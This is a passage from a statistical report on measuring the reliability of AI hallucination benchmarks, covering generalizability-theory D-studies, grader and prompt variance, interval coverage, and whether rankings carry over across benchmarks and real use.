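|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 5.6 points | 0.49 | 13.2 points |
| 250 | 4 | 1 | 4.2 points | 0.63 | 9.4 points |
| 125 | 4 | 2 | 4.0 points | 0.65 | 8.3 points |

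Most of the improvement comes from the extra formats. Going from one format to four removes 15 of the 31.6 points of error variance, while cutting the questions from 1,000 to 250 adds only 1.2. Adding a second grader removes another 3 but requires halving the remaining questions, so the net gain is small.

If the evaluator treats the first design's single format as fixed, G rises from 0.49 to (30 + 20)/(50 + 11.6) = 0.81, because the interaction between models and formats then counts as real differences between models. The answers are the same, and the higher coefficient supports a claim about that format only, for example short answers. For someone who wants to know how the models compare when they write emails, the coefficient is still 0.49.

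The rates themselves are much less certain than the ranking. With format treated as random, the first design has an absolute standard error of 13 points, mostly because formats differ widely in difficulty. A measured rate of 36% would then be compatible with anything from about 10% to 62%. With format treated as fixed, the standard error is still 7.4 points, mainly because the design uses a single grader, whose strictness shifts every model's rate.

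### When answers and gradings have different prices

The three designs use the same number of gradings but not the same number of answers. The first two need 1,000 answers from each model, and the third needs only 500 because both graders mark the same ones. If an answer costs a and a grading costs b, the cost per model is

n_q × n_w × n_f × (a + n_g × b)

Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook uses the D-study to find the numbers of items and raters that give the highest G for each budget. It assumes that items are cheap and raters expensive, which fits human graders. But a model that searches the web and reasons at length may cost far more per answer than an AI grader that compares a short answer with a key.

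The next table assumes a budget of $110 per model for the invented case, with four formats and one wording. In the columns for expensive answers, an answer costs 10 cents and a grading costs 1 cent. In the columns for expensive gradings, these prices are swapped.

| Graders per answer | Questions, expensive answers | G | Questions, expensive gradings | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 0.63 | 250 | 0.63 |
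| 2 | 229 | 0.68 | 130 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 211 | 0.69 | 88 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 183 | 0.70 | 53 | 0.61 |

Having several graders mark each answer makes sense when answers are expensive. If gradings are expensive instead, two graders per answer is best here, and five would be worse than one because the budget would cover so few questions.

The evaluator can use several graders more cheaply by splitting the 250 questions among five of them, so that each answer is marked only once. This gives a G of 0.70 for the price of one grader per answer. Each grader must mark every model's answers to their assigned questions, so that differences in strictness cancel when the models are compared.

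The same approach works for formats and wordings. If the evaluator asks 1,000 different questions, each in one of four formats and one of three wordings, and one of two graders marks each answer, G is 0.73. The number of answers and gradings per model stays at 1,000. This design has a higher G than the crossed designs because it keeps all 1,000 questions.

This design works well for the final evaluation, once the components are known, but poorly for the G-study, which needs overlap to separate them. Some overlap is still worthwhile in the final evaluation. If two graders both mark 50 of the questions, the evaluator can at least notice when one of them starts grading oddly.

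*Efficient multiprompt evaluation of LLMs* introduces PromptEval, a method that fits a statistical model to share information across questions and wordings, so it doesn't need an answer for every combination. On MMLU, it could accurately estimate the spread of accuracy over 100 prompt templates using only as many evaluations as running the benchmark with two templates.

Gains in precision from a better plan can be modest. Messing compared the usual AILuminate design of one prompt and one grader with plans that used fewer test items and more graders. At the same cost, the best of these plans lowered the standard error by only 9%. Using three prompts and three graders lowered it by 49%, but most of that reduction came from spending nine times as much.

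### Messing's test on MMLU

MMLU has an answer key, so Messing could check a D-study's recommendations without graders. The outcome is accuracy on multiple-choice questions rather than a hallucination rate. The table breaks down the variance of a single answer's score in the five-prompt analysis, which covers 72,000 answers from three models to 200 questions.

| Component | Share of the variance of one answer |
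|---|---|
| Questions within a category | 43.4% |
| Question by model | 20.6% |
| Chance and remaining interactions | 19.8% |
| Question by wording | 7.6% |
| Categories | 6.2% |
| Wording by model | 1.5% |
| Models | 0.5% |
| Wordings | 0.5% |

Wording matters more than this table suggests. The components for wording alone and for the wording-by-model interaction add up to only about 0.003 of a total variance of 0.144, but with a single prompt, all of that variance stays in a model's average score and produces a standard error of more than five percentage points. The question components are 35 times as large, but averaging over 200 questions reduces them to about 0.0005, a standard error of a little over two points. The faulty fifth prompt, which left out the answer instruction, probably inflates the wording figures a good deal. In the analysis with the four equivalent prompts, wording accounts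 for only 2.7% of the variance of the average.

Messing then simulated three ways to allocate the same number of model calls. The first used one prompt and asked every question three times. The second also used one prompt but asked each question once, leaving calls for more questions. The third used the D-study to choose whether to add questions, prompts or repeated runs at each call budget.

The D-study's plan added questions first, then more prompts once all 200 questions were in use. The one-run plan stopped improving at that point because it had no way to use more calls, and the three-run plan had used two thirds of its calls on repetitions that hardly helped. At larger numbers of calls, the D-study's plan had roughly half the error of the three-run plan. This is plausible, since averaging over four wordings halves the part of the standard error that comes from wording.

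The intervals improved too. Over 1,000 simulations, the three-run plan's 95% intervals contained the target 91% to 93% of the time. The D-study's intervals contained it at least 98% of the time, so they were somewhat wider than necessary.

Adding new questions before repeating runs would probably also be the better order for a factual benchmark with an answer key. A new question averages out chance, question difficulty and the interaction between models and questions, usually for the same price as a repeated run, which averages out only chance. The size of the gain is less likely to carry over, because it depends on the pool having only 200 questions, and an evaluator with thousands might not run out.

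### More data, worse intervals

A larger sample can make a misleading interval more misleading. Messing showed this with 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, in which people had voted for one of two answers. Three AI graders scored the answers under five wordings of the grading instructions. The scores reflect which answer is better, so a more truthful answer could still lose.

Messing treated the average over all matches, graders and wordings as the target, then repeatedly drew smaller samples and scored each with one grader and one wording. The usual 95% interval, which accounts only for the sampling of matches, contained the target about 95% of the time with 100 matches but only 79% of the time with 2,000. Coverage stayed at 95% or above for intervals that also accounted for graders and wordings.

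The coverage falls because a small error doesn't shrink as matches are added. The target was a proportion of about 0.39, so sampling alone gives a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points with 100 matches and 1.1 with 2,000. By a rough calculation, combinations of grader and wording need to differ by a standard deviation of only 1.3 points to bring the coverage down to 79% with 2,000 matches. That difference is negligible next to the sampling error with 100 matches but larger than the sampling error with 2,000. With 20,000 matches, it would reduce the coverage to under 40%.

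The target is the panel's own average, so good coverage doesn't mean the panel agrees with people. Messing checked that agreement separately and found that the averaged scores matched individual human votes 7.9 percentage points more often than a single grader's scores did.

Averaging also reduces how much developers can gain by exploiting noise. Messing estimates that a developer who submitted 27 variants of a model and published only the best could gain 56 points on Arena's rating scale if the benchmark used one configuration. With the planned design, the estimated gain falls to 32 points.

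### What reruns leave out

Messing objects to intervals based only on reruns because reruns keep the questions, prompt, format and grader fixed. Such an interval can show how much the score varies by chance, but Messing regards it as a lower bound on the full uncertainty.

The invented case shows how low that bound can be. Assume half of the residual is chance, and the evaluator runs the first design (1,000 questions, one wording, one format, one grader) five times and averages the results. The table gives 95% intervals for one model's hallucination rate.

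| What the interval allows for | Width |
|---|---|
| New runs | ± 0.7 points |
| New runs and questions | ± 2.5 points |
| New runs, questions, wordings and graders | ± 14.5 points |
| All of these and new formats | ± 25.9 points |

All four are correct answers to different questions. The first is right for an engineer who wants to know whether rerunning the same test today would reproduce yesterday's score, but leaderboard readers will almost certainly interpret it more broadly.

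Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a sample from a larger unseen population, which corresponds to the second row, and gives formulas on that basis for comparing two models and planning an evaluation. This improves on reruns, and may be nearly enough for a benchmark with an answer key and one standard prompt. When answers need a grader, it still leaves out most of the uncertainty in this example. None of the 13 benchmarks and annotation studies that Messing surveyed separated the variance due to prompts, temperature or interactions.

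### How far to trust the predictions

A D-study treats the estimated variance components as the true values. In the invented case, the estimated model component of 30 would be very uncertain if it came from a G-study of twelve models. With normal effects, its 95% interval would run from about 15 to 87. Even if the evaluator knew every other component exactly, G for the design with 250 questions and four formats could then be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.83. The relative standard error of 4.2 points doesn't depend on the model component, which is one more reason to plan in percentage points.

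Choosing between plans is easier than predicting their precision. In Messing's main simulations, the D-study picked the most useful change to a design 98% of the time. It did little better than chance when two changes were almost equally good, but in those cases the choice hardly matters. A pilot of 30 items and three prompts, taken from a larger study of how AI models grade political content, ranked the components correctly for both scoring methods. Its prediction of the error variance was within 5.8% for comparisons of two answers but 25.5% too low for ratings on a scale. The pilot data were also part of the full study, so predictions from a fresh sample might have been less accurate.

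The final intervals are also less reliable when there are few conditions. With three wordings, Messing's simple 95% intervals covered the target only 80% to 90% of the time. A *parametric bootstrap*, which simulates many new data sets from the fitted model and repeats the analysis on each, raised coverage to about 95%.

**Targets.** The aim of many D-studies is to find the cheapest design with a G of 0.8, a conventional target that is less demanding than it sounds. At a G of 0.8, the relative error variance is a quarter of the model variance, so the smallest detectable difference between two models is about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the models' universe scores, or 7.6 points in the invented case. If the universe scores are normally distributed, only about a third of model pairs differ by that much.

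It would be better to start from the smallest difference between models that matters. A buyer who cares about a five-point difference needs a relative error variance of at most (5/1.96)²/2 = 3.25, which corresponds to a G of 0.90 here. With a different set of models, the same five-point difference would correspond to a different G.

A fixed number of runs is an even worse target. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, studied how many times to repeat a prompt when counting the brands that language models recommend. The coefficient in that study describes how well the counts distinguish one prompt from another. To reach 0.8, the number of runs has to be

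n = 4 × residual variance / variance between prompts

Across 250 different questions, five runs gave a G of 0.96, and one or two would have been enough for 0.8. For five versions of a single question, five runs gave a G of only 0.27, because the versions barely differed. At that value, the formula gives about 54 runs to reach 0.8. But the 95% interval for the 0.27 estimate went from 0.00 to 0.52, so about 18 runs could be enough, or no number of runs might be.

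The first version of Żatuchin's paper recommended fixed numbers of runs. Żatuchin withdrew that advice after finding that the analysis code had replaced the real data with artificial data, and now recommends a pilot instead. The corrected results show why no single number of runs could suit both cases.

The D-study formulas predict G for any number of conditions, including numbers that nobody has tested. To reach a G of 0.8 in the invented case, the evaluator could split 1,000 questions among eight formats, three wordings and three graders. This assumes that the four new formats would resemble the four in the G-study. But the evaluator has probably already used the most common formats, and the next four may be less typical and affect the models more unevenly.

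Changing the graders can also invalidate a plan. Messing had three sets of AI graders mark the same 24 safety items. The interaction between item and grader accounted for 23.8% of the variance with the original set and 60.6% with three newer, stronger models. An evaluator who planned with the original set and then upgraded would have used too few graders.

Messing also simulated using components from one kind of model to plan an evaluation of another. Predictions based on low-noise models were off by 55% to 59% when applied to noisier ones, and predictions in the other direction were off by 127% to 154%. The recommended change to the design was wrong in only 9% to 13% of cases. It is therefore reasonable to use old components to choose design changes, but not to estimate the interval around a new result.

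### What to report

A reader can't tell from a hallucination rate which plan produced it. Messing's checklist for studies that use language models as measuring instruments covers the exact prompts, the model versions, the settings, the number of runs and, for the most thorough reports, the components and the reasons for the design. For a hallucination rate, a report should state:

- **The universe.** This includes the object of measurement, what counts as a hallucination, how refusals enter the rate, and which facets are random and which are fixed. Someone who reads "format: fixed, short answers only" knows not to apply the result to emails.
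- **The conditions.** The evaluator should publish every wording and say who or what wrote it, describe how the questions were chosen, and name the models and graders with their versions, dates, settings and instructions. The number of questions, wordings, formats, graders and runs belongs here, along with the number of missing or unreadable answers and whether the design was crossed or split.
- **The components.** They should be in their original units and have their own intervals. If they come from an earlier study or a pilot, the report should identify it.
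- **The intervals.** Each one needs a label that lists the sources of error it allows for. Comparisons between models need the relative error, and individual rates need the absolute error.

In the invented case, an evaluator might limit the claim to short answers and split 1,000 questions among three wordings and five graders, which would give a G of 0.92 for that format. The published result for one model could then read: "The model gave a false answer to 31% of short-answer questions, counting refusals as not false (95% interval 24% to 38%, allowing for new questions, wordings and graders). Differences of less than about six points between models may be due to the choice of questions, wordings or graders."

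## Testing whether results carry over to other benchmarks, models and uses

A G coefficient is also a prediction about what a second evaluation would find. Suppose two teams test the same models, each with its own random draw of questions, wordings and graders from the same universe. A model's two rates have its universe score in common, but their errors are independent. The covariance between the two sets of rates is therefore σ²(m), the variance of each set is σ²(m) + σ²(δ), and the expected correlation is roughly

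σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(δ)] = G

Main effects do not affect the correlation, because they shift every model's rate by the same amount. If the rates are roughly normally distributed, the two evaluations will put a fraction ½ + arcsin(G)/π of model pairs in the same order. At the conventional G of 0.8, that is about 80% of pairs.

A generalizability coefficient (G) applies only to the universe of conditions that the evaluator sampled, so a high G on one benchmark doesn't show that another benchmark would rank the models similarly.

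### The benchmark as a facet

To test whether results carry over to other benchmarks, an evaluator can run the same models on several benchmarks and treat the benchmark, b, as a random facet. The relative error then has the same form as for subject areas, with the interaction between models and benchmarks, σ²(mb), replacing the one between models and areas. But benchmarks usually differ in more than their subject. The format, the grader and the treatment of refusals may all change at once, and σ²(mb) includes the interactions of all of them with the models.

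Suppose σ²(m) and σ²(mb) are both 0.0025, the residual is 0.1075, and each benchmark has 1,000 questions. Models' scores on two fresh sets of questions from the same benchmark would correlate at 0.98. Their scores on two different benchmarks would correlate at only 0.49, and about a third of the model pairs would change order between them. Adding questions could raise the correlation between benchmarks to 0.50 at most.

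The level of a rate carries over even less well, because absolute error also includes differences in overall difficulty between benchmarks. *HalluScore* reports a factual hallucination rate above 80% for OpenAI's o3 on Arabic questions that tend to provoke hallucinations, while the same model had a rate of 2.7% on HalluWorld's text lists of rooms and objects.

### Noise or a different construct?

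Two benchmarks can disagree because they are noisy or because they measure different *constructs*, meaning different abilities or tendencies. The standard correction for unreliability helps to separate these explanations:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

Suppose two hallucination benchmarks correlate at 0.45 and have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7. Even if they measured the same construct, measurement error would limit their expected correlation to about √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.65. The corrected value, 0.45/0.65 = 0.69, estimates their correlation without measurement error. Measurement error explains a good part of the disagreement, but the benchmarks still seem to measure somewhat different things. If both reliabilities had been 0.95, the corrected value would have been 0.47, and measurement error would explain very little of the disagreement.

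The correction can mislead if the reliabilities leave out a source of error. Suppose both evaluators estimated reliability by rerunning the same questions and got 0.98. The corrected correlation would be 0.46, and the benchmarks would appear to measure different constructs. But the correlation would be low because of noise from the choice of questions, which rerunning the same questions can't detect.

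Shared errors have the opposite effect. If both benchmarks use a grader that is biased against one model's style, that model will do worse on both. This raises the observed correlation, and the correction then inflates it further, sometimes above 1.

The correction also magnifies the uncertainty that comes from testing few models. With ten models, the 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.45 runs from −0.25 to 0.84. Dividing by 0.65 widens it to −0.39 to 1.30, which is too wide to be useful. Even with 50 models, the corrected interval runs from about 0.30 to 1.00.

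A buyer choosing a model from existing scores should use the uncorrected 0.45, because the corrected value applies to error-free benchmarks, which the buyer doesn't have.

### Five models on four benchmarks

*Safety Under Scaffolding* includes a generalizability analysis with benchmark and scaffold as random facets. It covers five models, each tested on four benchmarks, both directly and through three kinds of agent software. The G coefficient for the average over all 16 combinations was 0.251, and the interaction between models and benchmarks accounted for 58.8% of the random variance.

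That share appears to leave out general differences in difficulty between benchmarks. In the paper's separate analysis of individual outcomes, benchmarks account for 15.1% of the variance and their interaction with models for only 1.9%. The published coefficients imply standard deviations of about 2.6 percentage points for general differences between models and about 8 points for the model-by-benchmark interaction. A model's position therefore depends much more on the benchmark than on any general tendency to be safe. With four benchmarks, G would stay below about 0.3 even with unlimited questions and scaffolds.

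Only one of the four benchmarks, TruthfulQA, concerns truthfulness. The others test social bias, agreement with a user's opinions, and whether models refuse harmful requests but answer harmless ones. The low coefficient is therefore mostly evidence that a model's performance on one of these kinds of safety is a poor guide to its performance on the others. Citing it as evidence that hallucination benchmarks give conflicting results would be wrong.

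Five models are also too few to estimate G precisely. Its 95% interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879, and the estimate changes a lot with the analysis. It rises to 0.58 without the benchmark on agreeing with users, is 0.37 when REML is used to include a sixth model with incomplete data, and falls to 0.00 when the excluded records are restored. The paper reasonably concludes that the data can't justify using one composite safety score to decide whether to release a model, though they also can't show that such a score would be worthless.

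### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. After dropping eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings, they compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

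Benchmarks for the same capability usually agreed. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly, and some pairs about refusal, bias or detecting unsafe content had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues don't treat this as proof that the benchmarks are bad, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that needn't correlate.

None of the groups was called truthfulness or hallucination. TruthfulQA was in the knowledge group, along with MMLU, two sets of medical and science questions, and a set of questions from Google searches. For four of these five benchmarks, the researchers also checked whether one underlying ability could predict a model's answers on a pair of benchmarks as well as two separate abilities could. Using separate abilities improved the prediction by only 0.002 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with an average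 improvement of 0.032 within safety concepts.

On this evidence, TruthfulQA ranks models much as other knowledge tests do, at least in its multiple-choice form. But the models with published sizes ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, so differences in general ability could explain much of the agreement. The study also scored refusals as wrong on questions with a right answer, so its scores can't distinguish a model that invents answers from one that admits ignorance. Hallucination rates are often meant to measure that difference.

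Among the study's reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, similarity in rankings was more strongly associated with sharing a score format (regression coefficient 0.275) than with sharing a concept (0.138). When Desai and colleagues distinguished only between benchmarks with and without an AI grader, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of sharing a concept disappeared. If the same holds for hallucination, two benchmarks may agree partly because AI models grade both of them, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that either one measures factual errors.

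Even the same benchmark can rank models differently when different projects run it. Desai and colleagues compared their results for three models with those of HELM, an earlier evaluation project that included worked examples in its prompts. The average rank correlation between the two projects was only 0.25 on four benchmarks that required an exact text match, including a test of factual recall called WikiFact, compared with 0.74 on ten others. Without worked examples, some models began with an explanation and reached the length limit before giving the answer. Three models is a very small sample, but rankings on such exact-match benchmarks may depend more on following the format than on knowing the fact.

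### Old questions and fresh ones

In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) ranked models on newly generated questions and compared the ranking with that of aiXamine, an existing leaderboard whose hallucination score includes SimpleQA, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Their software generated the questions from Wikipedia pages, discarded those whose answers the source passage didn't support, and favoured those that separated a panel of models well.

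The old and new tests put 77.9% of 190 model pairs in the same order. The table uses Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The last column converts tau to the share of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties.

| Existing test | Kendall's tau with the new questions | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.695 | 85% |
| TriviaQA | 0.653 | 83% |
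| TruthfulQA | 0.289 | 64% |
| Combined hallucination score | 0.567 | 78% |

Whether 78% is low depends partly on how consistent the new test is across versions. Deniz and colleagues generated it three times, and on average two versions put about 87% of pairs in the same order. So even if the constructs matched perfectly, more than one pair in ten would probably be in a different order. SimpleQA and TriviaQA come close to that limit.

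TruthfulQA falls well short of it. Its questions are about common misconceptions, so a model that knows many obscure facts can still do badly by repeating popular falsehoods. TruthfulQA therefore probably falls short because it measures a different construct, although the correlation is itself uncertain (p = 0.079). The result is also hard to reconcile with the knowledge group of Desai and colleagues, where TruthfulQA behaved like the other tests. The two studies used different models and companion tests, and the new Wikipedia questions required models to produce an answer.

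The models' scores changed more than their ranking. GPT-5 scored 83.9% on the existing tests and 92.9% on the new ones, while Grok 4 scored 66.0% and 90.7%. All 14 models in the main comparison scored higher on the new questions. Refusals counted as free of hallucination there, but models declined only 2.3% of questions on average, so this had little effect on the ranking.

Combining tests can hide agreement as well as create it. In the safety part of the same study, the leaderboard's overall score had a tau of −0.016 with results on newly generated harmful requests. That score averaged seven tests of whether models refuse such requests and two tests of whether their output contains harmful language. The seven refusal tests alone had a tau of 0.670. Models that refused often did well on the refusal tests but poorly on the language tests, so the two patterns cancelled out in the average. A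 hallucination score that mixes factual recall with faithfulness to documents could hide agreement in the same way.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Many hallucination tests use errors that researchers have planted in correct text. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked whether performance on planted errors carries over to natural errors, which models made themselves. Its benchmark, HaluCheck, measures how well models *detect* hallucinations, not how often they produce them. The table shows how scores on HaluCheck correlated with scores on natural errors across 14 models.

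| Material | Correlation for accuracy | Correlation for F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese text | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| English text | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Records of AI agents at work (English) | 0.17 | 0.69 |

F1 combines the share of hallucinations a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are right. For text, planted errors are a good stand-in for real hallucinations when ranking detectors.

The accuracy result for agents is much less clear. With 14 models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.17 runs from about −0.40 to 0.64. Thirteen of the models had accuracies between 66% and 72% on the planted agent errors, a range so narrow that noise could hide a real relationship.

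There is some evidence that models that are better at detecting errors also produce fewer of them. Qiu and colleagues had the models write descriptions in Chinese of people, places and other subjects from Wikipedia, and checked the facts. The share of correct facts correlated at 0.83 with the models' ability to locate planted errors in Chinese text. Both tasks draw on factual knowledge, which probably explains most of the correlation.

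Improvements from training carried over less well than rankings did. Qiu and colleagues trained two small models on planted errors, and the models got better at finding such errors in new text. On outside benchmarks, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and agent records. A benchmark that ranks existing models well can therefore still be a poor one to train on.

*K-FinHallu* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations about Korean finance, checked whether models make the types of error it plants. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered 404 of its prompts freely, and 282 of the 808 responses contained hallucinations, including all five planted types. This shows that the types are realistic, but a benchmark with equal numbers of planted and correct answers can't show how common they are in practice.

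### Newer and more closely matched models

The same measurement error gives a lower G when the models' scores are closer together, as they are among the best models on AA-Omniscience. The table shows how quickly G falls as the spread of scores narrows, with the relative error held at 1.5 percentage points. It uses the invented benchmark from the start of the report, with 500 questions.

| Standard deviation of universe scores | G | Pairs in the same order on fresh questions |
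|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.92 | 87% |
| 3 points | 0.81 | 80% |
| 2 points | 0.65 | 73% |
| 1 point | 0.32 | 60% |

Leaderboard readers usually care most about the few best models, which are likely to be in the lower rows.

The scores published by Deniz and colleagues show the same effect. The existing and new tests correlate at 0.87 across the 14 models in their main comparison, but at only 0.23 across the eight models ranked fourth to eleventh on the existing tests. Those eight are within two points of each other on the new questions, so even small errors can change their order.

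The error may not stay fixed for newer models either. When fewer answers are false, the chance variation in each verdict also shrinks, which partly offsets the smaller spread. But new models may have seen old benchmark questions during training, which can raise their scores without making them more reliable on other questions. Evaluators should therefore re-estimate the components periodically on a small group of current models.

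### From benchmarks to real use

Published comparisons between a model's hallucination rate on a benchmark and its rate in everyday use are hard to find. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) notes that existing datasets mostly test isolated tasks and whether the final output is correct. People use models with search tools, in long conversations and as agents, and each of these uses can change both the hallucination rate and how models rank.

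When a system looks up evidence before answering, its measured hallucination rate depends heavily on which responses the evaluator counts. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (2026) tested such a system on four benchmarks, and the retrieved evidence supported between 78.8% and 86.4% of the claims in factual answers. The hallucination rate on one set of numerical questions was 33.1%, which the paper attributes to small mismatches in units or in the year of the data. On another benchmark, the rate was 15.5% among 34 factual answers. The other 116 responses correctly said that the question had no answer, so the rate over all 150 was only about 3.5%. A company whose users rarely ask unanswerable questions should expect a rate closer to 15.5% than to 3.5%.

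Agents can have very low hallucination rates when hallucination is defined narrowly. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) had models explore databases on their own and report what they found. The hallucination rate was zero for most models and below 5% for the rest. But it counted only true statements that the data didn't adequately support, such as correctly attributing a change in a company's finances to an acquisition that the database didn't mention. Because it excluded false statements, it can't be compared with an ordinary rate of false answers.

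The software around a model, called a scaffold, can also change its benchmark results. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, one scaffold split each question into smaller tasks, gave them to separate copies of the model, and combined the results. This lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 19 points on average, with drops ranging from 1 to 38 points depending on the model. The copies often didn't see the answer options, so they were in effect answering a different kind of question. Another scaffold, which let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, changed the average by less than two points. Scores from direct questioning may therefore carry over to some agent systems but not others.

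A benchmark may also contain few questions like the ones users ask. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, built a search tool that finds benchmark questions relevant to a described use. Some of the best models on a multiple-choice test of Hindu knowledge were nearly the worst on sentence-completion items about Hinduism from another benchmark. The two sets differ in both format and content, so it is unclear which caused the reversal. Someone choosing a model to answer questions about Hinduism would still have to read the test questions before trusting either ranking.

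*Knowledge without Wisdom* is the nearest thing to a full test of real-world value. It had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons, then compared their ratings with those of trained observers and with how much the teachers' pupils learned. Models that agreed more with the observers did not agree more with the learning gains, and many models' ratings were negatively related to learning. The choice of model and prompt explained only 15% of the variance in the errors, so switching models would not have helped much. The models were judging teaching rather than making factual claims, but hallucination rates could also be a poor guide to real-world value if, say, a model with few errors overall made the ones that led to bad decisions.

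A company can choose a model by running each candidate in its finished system on 400 requests from its own records and having experts check the answers. With a residual variance component of 0.1075, the relative standard error would be 1.6 percentage points and the smallest detectable difference about 4.5 points. Four candidates would be too few to estimate the correlation between the company's hallucination rates and those from any public benchmark, but the company wouldn't need that correlation to choose a model.

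### Would more benchmarks solve the problem?

One response to this disagreement is to sample more benchmarks and scaffolds. *Safety Under Scaffolding* predicts that G would rise from 0.251 to 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds. Based on the variance components implied by its results, reaching 0.8 would take at least 40 benchmarks. Using only factual tests would probably take fewer, because their results would agree more closely.

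A total score can be useful even when its parts correlate weakly. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up five signs because each matters for the baby's condition, even though the signs need not correlate. A hallucination index could likewise combine recall, summarising and search, provided its publisher explained why each part was included and how much it counted.

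The objection is that different users, like the law firm and the hospital in the earlier example, need different weights, and more sampling can't determine them. A firm that always supplies the documents needs to know how faithfully a model sticks to them, while the operator of a chatbot without search needs the error rate for answers from memory. Adding more benchmarks of both kinds would only make the average of the two more precise.

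The objection seems right for a reader with one of these uses, and separate rates are more helpful to that reader than an average. A single index makes more sense for tracking whether models in general are improving.
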